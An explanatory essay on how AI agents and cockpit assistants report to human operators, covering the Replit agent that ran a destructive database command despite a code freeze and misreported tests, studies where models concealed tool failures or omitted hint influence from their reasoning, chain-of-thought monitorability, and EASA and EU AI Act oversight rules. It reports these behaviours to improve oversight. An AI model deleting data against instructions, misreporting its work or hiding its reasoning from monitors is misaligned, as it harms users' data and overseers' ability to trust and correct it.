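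The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets a similar standard. It asks Claude to work as a conscientious professional would, which includes being open about what it did and did not do, how confident it is, and what it got wrong. Claude should share relevant information by default and may leave things out for good reasons, but it should not use true statements or selective framing to create a false impression.

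Both companies therefore allow a short report, provided that the omissions do not mislead. In the payment-card example, the agent can leave out the thirty files it read but did not change. A skipped test that the agent considers irrelevant is more difficult. To apply the rule, the agent has to know what would matter to the developer, and it may have skipped the test because it misunderstood that.

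A rule against lying might not have helped Lemkin much, because an agent can be wrong about backups without lying. A more useful rule would require the agent to say how it knows what it reports. An operator would need to respond very differently to "I tried to restore the data and it failed" than to "I don't think Replit can restore databases."

Rules also need enforcement. Lemkin's freeze was a rule, and Tianzhou (2026), in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, calls a rule in a prompt "a request, not a lock". Training may shape behavior more strongly than a prompt does. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's specific training against deception explains why GPT-5 did so well when the file did not exist. But when the file-reading tool was broken, GPT-5 concealed the failure 62.5% of the time.

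### Reports that carry evidence

An agent can attach evidence that the operator can check without trusting the agent's description. Common kinds include:

- a diff, which shows the lines that a change added to and removed from each file
- a test log, which lists the tests that ran and their results
- a screen recording, which shows the finished software in use
- an audit log, which lists the commands that a database carried out and which account sent each one

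Each kind of evidence has gaps. A diff of the code could not have shown Lemkin that his records were gone, because they were in the database. A recording of his app might have looked fine if the agent had filled the app with fictional people. Long recordings also take time to watch, so a short clip of the changed feature would usually be more useful.

Who produces the evidence matters more than its format. Lemkin said the agent lied about a unit test, so its statement that the tests passed would have been weak evidence, even under the heading "Test log". A log saved directly by the test program is better, as long as the agent cannot edit it. The fake downloads in Guo and colleagues' study show the same problem with files. A document with the right name is evidence of a download only if something other than the agent recorded its source.

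Tianzhou applies this to databases, arguing that the system that runs a command should also write the record of it. He sells software that does this, but the argument is sound and matches the FAA's advice on independence. He also advises companies never to let the agent tell them whether data are recoverable. That seems slightly too strict, because an agent could usefully report that it had restored a backup to a separate copy of the database and include a row count from the database itself. The operator could then check the copy.

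Evidence also gives the operator more to read, and someone supervising several agents from one console will not open every log. So the report still has to be short, with each important statement linked to the record that supports it.

### A report Lemkin could have used

Suppose the agent had reported the deletion as soon as it happened. The report below uses details that emerged later and assumes that the agent had counted the remaining records and read Replit's guide:

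- **What happened:** At 4:26 a.m. the agent ran `npm run db:push` on the live database, despite the freeze and without permission. [Command log]
- **What is affected:** The executive and company tables are empty. They held 1,206 and 1,196 records at the last count. [Row counts]
- **What is unverified:** The agent has not checked the other tables, or whether these two were already empty before the command ran.
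- **What can be undone:** Replit's guide says a rollback restores the database. The agent has not tried it. A rollback would also discard any code changes made since the saved state.
- **Decision needed:** Should the agent roll back to the last saved state before 4:26? It will change nothing until you reply.

The report has no apology, severity score or account of the agent's feelings, because none of these would help Lemkin decide what to do. It also does not explain why the agent ran the command. That question matters, but it can wait until the data are safe, and the agent's answer would need checking.

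Ordinary software could fill in the first two lines from the database's records, which would make them the closest to instrument readings. The third line is the hardest to write well because the agent has to recognise what it has not checked. A fixed list of expected checks would help it do that.

The line on recovery includes what a rollback would undo, because Lemkin had just spent a day rewriting the app's main pages. Replit's guide said a rollback also reverted the agent's conversation context, so he would have been wise to save the transcript first. A report should also give any deadline for recovery. Replit now lets customers restore a live database to an earlier point within 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan.

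## A model's written reasoning as a status display

Replit's agent described the deleted database only when Lemkin asked about it. But many language models write out their reasoning as they work, and an operator who reads this chain of thought may see a mistake before the agent acts on it. The text might therefore serve as a live status display in words anyone can read.

A model's written reasoning can work as a status display only if the operator can follow the text and the text contains the reasoning that led to the action. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls these properties legibility and coverage.

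### The case for reading it

Suppose the payment-card agent writes that it will reject cards from the first day of their expiry month. A developer who reads this can correct the agent before it edits any files, without reading code or waiting for a test to fail.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, make the strongest case for using a model's written reasoning. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They report that when models exploit a flaw in a test or follow instructions on a malicious web page, they often write this openly in their reasoning, as in "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

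One reason to expect a model's written reasoning to reflect how it reaches an answer is that some tasks are too hard for it to do without writing. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can complete before producing the next token. To go further, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, as a person does in long multiplication on paper. On hard enough tasks, the text is therefore part of the computation. People can usually understand it because models learn to write from human language. Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't need to, but that habit is less dependable.

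Training may also make the written reasoning more useful as a status display, because developers reward reasoning models mainly for their final answers. The reasoning has been under less pressure to look good, so it may contain things that training would discourage in an answer.

Korbak and colleagues mainly have in mind an automated monitor that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. They accept that the text is incomplete and recommend monitoring it as one safety measure among several. A monitor that catches some bad plans is useful even if it misses others. A cockpit instrument has to meet a higher standard, because pilots also rely on it when it shows nothing wrong.

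### Testing the reasoning with hints

Researchers test faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what drove the answer, by changing something that they know affects the answer. The best-known experiment is by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports their results and repeats the method on more models. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Say it picks B.
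2. The researcher asks the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours D.
3. If the model switches to D, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, another model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

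In a 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues found that the written reasoning included what had changed the model's answer in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In the other 75% of Claude's cases, someone reading the reasoning would have seen an argument for the new answer with no mention of what had caused the change.

Young tested 12 models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Five of these added text to the question, and they changed the answer in about a third of the runs. The results for eight of the models show how much the rates vary. The last two columns come from a cruder search for keywords such as "professor":

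| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Keyword in the reasoning | Keyword in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
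| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 75% in the other, but Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in between, and the judges used different standards. For the professor hint, the rate across all 12 models was 54% when the judge asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and 97% when any mention of the professor counted. It is debatable whether reasoning is faithful if it mentions the professor but then argues for D on other grounds.

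The reasoning also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. The rate was 79% for a hint from supposedly unauthorised access to the answer key and 36% for a hint that the model had chosen D in an earlier conversation. An agent at work is more likely to meet an ordinary influence, such as a colleague's comment in the code, than a stolen answer key, so the lower figure may be the better guide for operators.

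Young interprets the near-empty last column as models suppressing what they had acknowledged in their reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that the models were told to select one answer, and a short reply has little room for anything else. Either way, an operator who reads only the final answer would usually miss the hint.

These experiments do not refute the case for reading a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues object that tests of this kind mostly use simple questions and don't separate what a model has to write from what it tends to write. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need several pages to work out a complicated plan. The mistake about "expired" is more like following a hint, though, because it is one small assumption that the model can adopt without writing it down.

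### What changed in 2026

The argument from long multiplication applies to fewer tasks as models get better at working without writing. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 safety researchers were saying OpenAI's Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak and has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

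UK AISI has since tested models on maths problems they had to solve without written working, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that the researchers estimated would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models they had tested before was about 6 minutes.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

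Mills (2026) points out in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer at the same time. That is good for operators overall, but it doesn't make the reasoning a better display. The 40-minute figure may not transfer directly from maths problems to programming tasks. Still, a person can decide what "expired" means in a few seconds, and a current model could probably do so without writing anything about it.

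### Prose instead of a panel

Even a complete account of the model's reasoning would be hard to use as a status display. A landing-gear display has a few possible states, such as up, down and moving, and its designer decides in advance how to show each one. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list an agent's possible actions and failures in advance, because developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions.

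Written reasoning has no fixed list of states, which is partly an advantage. If the agent discovers that the refund system uses a different expiry rule, it can write that down, although no designer planned an indicator for it. The disadvantage is that when the reasoning doesn't mention a problem, the operator has little evidence that there isn't one. An unlit fire warning is much stronger evidence that there is no fire, because its designer built it to light under known conditions and the crew can test it.

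Readers also often fail to notice missing steps in AI reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one piece of AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in a short illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers had altered many of the pieces, and asked every participant whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported an error in 69% of the pieces with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. Some of the 39% may have been guesses, since people also reported errors in 16% of the unaltered pieces.

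A missing step is probably harder to spot in a moral judgement than in a calculation, because moral judgements have no agreed answer. But missing steps were the most common kind of error when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models, and prose has no equivalent of a cockpit instrument's failure flag to mark them.

Reading also takes time. A pilot can check the airspeed in a glance, but a reader has to follow an argument in order. In Young's experiment, the wordiest model typically wrote 3,818 tokens for one multiple-choice question. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, that would take:

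3,818 × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 12 minutes

The briefest model's reasoning would take under three minutes. An agent that works for an hour may write far more than either.

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users about reading models' written reasoning. Several found it too long and repetitive, and four could not trace the conclusions back to their premises. Models often change course partway through, so a reader who skips ahead may pick up a plan the model has already dropped.

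The same habit means that position has no stable meaning in a chain of thought, unlike on a cockpit panel. "Delete the old customer table" could be the current plan, an option the model rejects two paragraphs later, or a line copied from a file. Some of the nine users read the opening plan most closely, while others looked for key assumptions or for repetition, which they took as a sign of difficulty.

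Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built a system that splits a model's written reasoning into sentences, labels each one by its role (such as plan, fact, calculation or self-check) and links each conclusion to the statements it depends on. It then searches the web to check facts and uses a logic program to check whether each conclusion follows. In their example, a model works out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It subtracts correctly but gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990. A diagram shows which later steps the error affects.

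Interviews with 16 users suggested that the system helped them find mistakes and their causes. But checking whether reasoning is correct is different from checking whether it is faithful. An agent's argument for a hotel could be true and logical but leave out the advertisement that decided the choice.

Diagrams may also make people feel surer without making them more accurate. *ReTrace* (2025) compared plain reasoning text with two kinds of diagram. Participants correctly judged 17 of 18 answers with the plain text, 16 of 18 with a timeline and 17 of 18 with the other diagram. Some said the diagrams made them more confident. The questions were easy, so the study cannot show whether the diagrams would help on hard ones.

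### The same system writes the report

A model's written reasoning has the same weakness as the Replit agent's report, because it comes from the system that also chooses the action. If the agent has misunderstood "expired", its explanation and its code will probably match, so a developer who compares them will find nothing wrong.

Showing the reasoning to people can also change it, which is not true of an altimeter reading. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should make the text visible so that users could report problems, but made no recommendation. If embarrassing passages became public, companies might train their models to write reasoning that looks safe, and readers would then learn less from it about what the model was doing.

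The wording can mislead even if nobody intends it to. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the odds that a reader would report an error were about 39% lower with phrases such as "without doubt" than with neutral wording. Readers did not report trusting the system more, so they may not have realised the phrases had made them less careful.

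Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested what written reasoning does to people's judgement. Their 125 participants had finished high school, and each judged eight AI answers to very hard maths, physics and chemistry problems. Half the answers were wrong. The participants fell into five groups, which saw different material alongside the answers:

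| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A second model's summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

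Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. In their data, however, the full reasoning led people to accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. The one-sided argument fits the abstract's description better. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences between groups in how many of these they accepted could easily be due to chance.

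When people said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Confusing reasoning was apparently a useful warning that something was wrong, and a tidier version might remove that warning.

### A summary by a second model

The usual remedy for long reasoning is to have another model shorten it. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already show users what appear to be summaries instead of the original text. Participants in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found summaries easier to follow than the original reasoning.

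But a summary adds another place where information can disappear. Suppose a model's reasoning acknowledges the real influence on its answer 75% of the time, about the rate Young found for DeepSeek-R1. If the second model keeps that detail in 90% of its summaries, the operator will see it in:

0.75 × 0.90 ≈ 68% of cases

The 90% is invented for illustration, and a summary can also add errors. The second model might report a plan that the first had dropped, or make tentative reasoning sound certain. An operator who suspects a problem then has to read the original, which the summary was meant to avoid. Linking each sentence of the summary to the passage behind it would at least make that quicker. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues' diagrams similarly let users open the original text.

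In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people with the summary judged 56% of answers correctly, compared with 60% for those with the full reasoning. That difference is too small to show that either format helped more. The summary seemed to help least among people who thought they might be able to solve a problem with more time. They judged 52% correctly with the summary and 62% with the full reasoning, but this comparison uses even fewer answers.

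A second model may be more useful as a critic. The people who read arguments for and against each answer, which also came from a second model, accepted the fewest wrong answers. For the payment-card agent, the argument against its change might be one sentence: "This change rejects cards during their last month of validity." A developer can check that in a minute without trusting either model.

The second model could also be the monitor that Korbak and colleagues describe, which would read all of the reasoning and alert the operator to particular passages. The reasoning would then be a part-time display.

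### Questions and extra sensors

One clear advantage of language over a gauge is that the operator can ask follow-up questions. A pilot who doubts an altimeter cannot ask it which pressure setting it is using or what would change the reading, but a developer can ask an agent what it took "expired" to mean, which files it did not open, and what evidence would show that it was wrong. Korbak and colleagues suggest that automated monitors could question agents too.

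The answers come from the same model, so they are most useful when the operator can check them. The operator can easily test "I treated cards as expired from the first day of the month" with a card, but "I chose this approach because it was the safest" is much harder to test. A model may also simply agree with a leading question, as seems to have happened with Lemkin's.

The hint experiments suggest that a better way to test a stated reason is to change one thing and run the task again. Suppose an agent says it picked some payment software for its speed, but the developer suspects it was influenced by a comment in the code recommending that software. The developer can delete the comment and repeat the task in a separate copy of the project. If the choice changes, the comment probably mattered. Models can give different answers to identical requests, so several runs would be more convincing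 than one. This test would be too slow for routine work but reasonable before an expensive decision.

Independent evidence can partly make up for the sensors that a chain of thought lacks. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence, so written reasoning is only one source of evidence. Logs and diffs show what the agent did, but not what it is about to do or why.

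A model's internal states might help with the second part. The model produces large sets of numbers called activations, and researchers have had some success in linking patterns in them to particular concepts. Korbak and colleagues propose checking whether tools that examine the model's internal workings also pick out the words that a monitor treats as important. In 2025 they thought such tools would need further breakthroughs to provide reliable, practical oversight. Operators who use a commercial model through its app usually cannot see its activations, so the developer would have to run the check for them.

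Such a check could be useful before it is good enough to serve as an instrument on its own. The airspeed alert on the 737 MAX reports only that two readings disagree. The check could likewise report that an agent's written reasoning disagrees with its recorded actions or with a reading of its internal state. The operator would not know which source to believe, but would know to pause the agent before its next irreversible step.

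## European rules for AI that reports to pilots and other operators

Manufacturers and researchers are developing AI assistants for the cockpit, so aviation regulators have to decide what these assistants should report to pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gave a detailed answer in a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. It covers what an assistant should explain, when and in how much detail, and how it should warn that conditions are outside its tested range.

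The paper isn't binding, but it shows manufacturers what EASA is likely to expect. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the agency proposed formal specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) in November 2025, with a three-month consultation. A second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation regulations, according to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of the next concept paper, which covers systems with more autonomy, and took comments until 12 August.

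### Who decides and who acts

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have:

| Level | What the AI system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the person can perceive | Decides and acts | Better detection of nearby aircraft |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Decides and acts | Recommending a diversion airport |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work | Directs, and can override | Setting up the aircraft for an approach |
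| 2B | Works towards a shared goal and can renegotiate who does what | Oversees, and can override | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Steps in only when needed | Drones that one person manages from the ground |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Nothing | Fully autonomous flight |

EASA's September summary for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (2026) also lists a Level 0 for AI that analyses information without dealing directly with a user.

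EASA uses the term cooperation for Level 2A and collaboration for Level 2B. At Level 2A, the system follows the agreed division of tasks and reports back. At Level 2B, it shares its assessment of the situation with the pilot, can propose a different plan and give reasons for it, and can take over a task partway through a flight. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) treats Level 2B as the point where AI departs from ordinary automation, and notes that no AI system in civil aviation yet collaborates with people in this way.

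A coding agent's level would depend on how the developer uses it. Discussing each plan with one agent is close to Level 2B, while running six agents from a console and looking at one only when a notification arrives is closer to Level 3A, even if the company selling the console calls the agents collaborators. EASA's 2024 guidance stops at Level 2, so EASA has only drafted the part of its framework that is closest to the console.

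EASA also will not initially accept machine learning in components that need either of the two highest levels of design assurance, which normally apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The 2025 proposal would stop safety-related systems from learning while in use. The head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

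The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the only decision-makers in safety-critical work and objects to giving AI any operational authority there, even limited authority. This conflicts with EASA's Level 2, where the system can select and carry out actions and the pilot can override it. EASA's position depends on the pilot noticing in time that an override is necessary, and the 747 pilots who overlooked changes of autopilot mode are a reason to take the objection seriously.

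### What an assistant should explain

European researchers have built prototypes that help pilots recover from a startling event, manage an unstable approach or find an alternative airport in bad weather. The airport prototype helps show what EASA's guidance would mean on a screen.

EASA considers an explanation relevant if the pilot can use it to judge whether the decision is appropriate. It suggests six kinds of information that an explanation might include. Suppose storms are approaching Geneva and the assistant recommends landing at Lyon:

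| Kind of information | What the pilot might see |
|---|---|
| The goal | Land with the required fuel reserve intact |
| The assumptions behind the training | Trained on airline flights to European airports |
| The reasoning in this case | Geneva is closer, but storms are likely on arrival |
| The context considered | Weather, runway length, wind and fuel |
| The trade-offs | Lyon takes 12 minutes longer but makes a second diversion less likely |
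| The sources | Airport weather reports from 14:20 |

The source matters because one pilot may be using the airport's report and the other the aircraft's radar. These sources may differ in their values and reliability, so EASA wants both pilots to work from the same data.

Showing all six lines would often be too much. EASA advises short explanations when time is critical and fuller ones when the pilot has little else to do, with more detail available on request. The assistant might therefore show "Lyon: storms likely at Geneva" and the time of the weather report, and make the rest available with one click. Cockpit displays similarly distinguish between information shown full-time and information shown part-time.

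EASA also suggests considering the pilot's trust when deciding how much detail to give, because a pilot who trusts the system may accept less. That seems risky to me, because a pilot who trusts the system too much is the most likely to accept a bad recommendation, and a shorter explanation would give that pilot fewer chances to notice the mistake. It would be safer to base the level of detail on the time available and the consequences of an error.

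When a system should explain itself depends on what it is about to do. If an assistant can lower the landing gear, it should tell the crew before doing so, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies and an unexpected change could startle them. In an emergency, the explanation may have to wait until afterwards. Training on how the system works also helps pilots interpret its behaviour without reading an explanation.

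Finally, EASA wants the manufacturer to ensure that each explanation is valid. The concept paper states this objective in one sentence and suggests no method for meeting it, though it suggests methods for most of the objectives around it. This may be the hardest requirement for a language model to meet, because the models in the hint experiments often left out what had changed their answers.

### Leaving the tested conditions

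EASA uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a manufacturer has specified that an AI component will work. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay inside that domain, in both range and distribution.

The distribution matters because values that are ordinary on their own can form an unusual combination. Suppose the diversion assistant's training data included crosswinds of up to 35 knots and temperatures down to −20°C, but hardly any flights with both. Checking each value separately would not flag a very cold, very windy airport, but checking against the distribution could warn that the training data included few flights in such conditions.

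The system should also monitor its outputs and its confidence in them. EASA wants the confidence figure to be based on measurements or on a calculation of uncertainty. That appears to rule out a figure that a language model simply states, unless someone has tested such figures against results.

A warning is of little use if the pilot doesn't know what to do next, so EASA wants training and instructions to include a procedure for each of these alerts. Crews already have such a procedure for the navigation display's warning about position uncertainty.

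EASA also expects a collaborating system to be able to diagnose whether it has stopped working, is producing inappropriate output, or is relying on unreliable information. For example, an AI system that gives clearances to aircraft by radio should detect that the transmitter has failed and that nobody is receiving its messages. Software can confirm a broken transmitter fairly easily, but recognising its own inappropriate output is much harder, as it is for an agent reviewing its own work.

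The European Cockpit Association also warns that an AI system at the limits of its domain may stop answering, or may offer "made-up solutions" without telling the user. Silence is easier for a pilot to notice. EASA told Halldale that its 2025 proposal addresses how systems behave when they receive data from outside their domain.

### Trials with crews

EASA expects manufacturers to test their designs with as broad a range of likely users as possible and to analyse the errors those users might make. For systems at Level 2, manufacturers should also show through trials that the system's picture of the situation matches the pilot's situation awareness. (EASA calls the system's version "situation representation", to avoid personifying AI.)

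An evaluator could pause a simulator without warning, ask the pilot about fuel, weather and the assistant's next action, and compare the answers with the system's data. A harder trial would give the diversion assistant a false weather report and count how many crews accepted its recommendation anyway.

The concept paper has no pass mark for either kind of trial. AC 25-11B gives designers angles they can measure, but under most of EASA's objectives for explanations, the manufacturer must define what is suitable and then meet that definition. This is reasonable for a technology that varies so much, but it allows a careless manufacturer to report meeting the same objective as a careful one.

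### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to many industries. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names
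- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a stop

The system should also, where appropriate, guide the overseer on whether, when and how to intervene. According to *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle), the words "where appropriate" suggest that lawmakers did not intend to require this guidance from every high-risk system.

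Article 14 would not normally apply to the payment-card agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring and credit scoring. The rules for those uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Article 14 affects aviation indirectly, because EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the part of the Act that contains it.

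The two approaches differ in how they handle automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to enable the overseer to remain aware of it, but a pilot who knows about automation bias can still accept the wrong airport at the end of a long flight. EASA starts from the errors that people are likely to make, and expects the manufacturer to look for them in trials and change the design. It also warns that the more often people have to acknowledge and approve an AI system's actions, the more their slips will matter, which fits the evidence on approval fatigue.

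EASA's 2026 draft proposes two kinds of oversight for Level 3, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, a separate system does the monitoring instead of a person. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14, so the draft may test what the article's legal duty allows.

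Delegated oversight resembles Claude Code's auto mode, and the permission study suggests that it could work better than oversight by a tired person. But Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", so someone would still have to set the watching system's limits, review its record and be able to stop it. A court might not consider even that enough.

### Which signals to show

Neither Article 14 nor EASA's objectives give a designer a finished list of what to put on the screen. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a general framework for human oversight that helps explain why such a list is hard to write. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and describe three ways it can do so:

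- The person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits.
- The person finds errors in the system's output and decides whether to override it.
- The person relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, ideally doing better than either would alone.

Someone taking over a task needs to know its current state, much as Bainbridge's plant operators did at the start of a shift. Someone looking for errors needs evidence about a particular output. Someone deciding when to rely on the system needs signals that distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, and many confidence figures do this poorly.

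The right signals also depend on who is watching. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, an AI tool checks brain scans for bleeding, highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability. The radiologist uses this information to judge one patient's scan, while a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the tool's performance, which no single scan would reveal. A company with many coding agents could divide the work similarly, with developers seeing the changes they have to judge and someone else tracking error rates across all the agents.

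Gaube and colleagues write that explanations, uncertainty and measures of the relevant risks "may be prerequisites" for effective oversight, and that the conditions for it are not yet understood. A designer would therefore have to test which signals to use for each task.

### Systems that converse freely

Article 14 applies to all high-risk systems and has no special rules for those that hold conversations. Gaube and colleagues include agents and the large general-purpose models behind them among the systems that need new forms of oversight. EASA goes into much more detail about conversation. Its 2024 paper contains objectives for assistants that speak natural language but, oddly, leaves large language models for later issues.

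*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* assumed in January 2025 that cockpit assistants would not use generative AI, at least under European law at the time. That assumption now looks too firm. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's 2026 draft covers language models and cautiously allows for off-the-shelf ones, with strict limits on how critical their role can be. In September, EASA still listed language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at a conference.

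EASA's 2024 objectives on conversation would be useful for any AI agent. EASA warns that a humanlike manner can make people too optimistic about what a system can do, so the assistant should explain its abilities and limits. It should also take turns, and stay quiet while the pilot is in another conversation unless it has something more urgent to report.

An assistant should detect when the pilot has misunderstood it. The signs include repeated requests for the same thing and corrections soon after an action. This requires the system to monitor the pilot, and EASA suggests detecting stress in the pilot's voice. The European Cockpit Association wants legal protection against the use of pilots' data for punishment or commercial gain. Without that protection, pilots might speak less freely to the assistant, which would make misunderstandings harder to detect.

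When free conversation works badly, EASA wants the system to be able to switch to fixed phrases, as pilots and controllers use on the radio. A fixed phrase makes clear which quantity is being discussed, its value, any qualification, and how the listener should acknowledge it. If the value were missing from "Fuel at Lyon, 2,400 kilograms, estimated, confirm", the gap would be obvious. However, fixed phrases are less pleasant than conversation, pilots have to remember them, and the system still has to hear them over cockpit noise. EASA therefore also expects another channel, such as a screen. It does not consider a mute button sufficient, because the pilot would still need the information.
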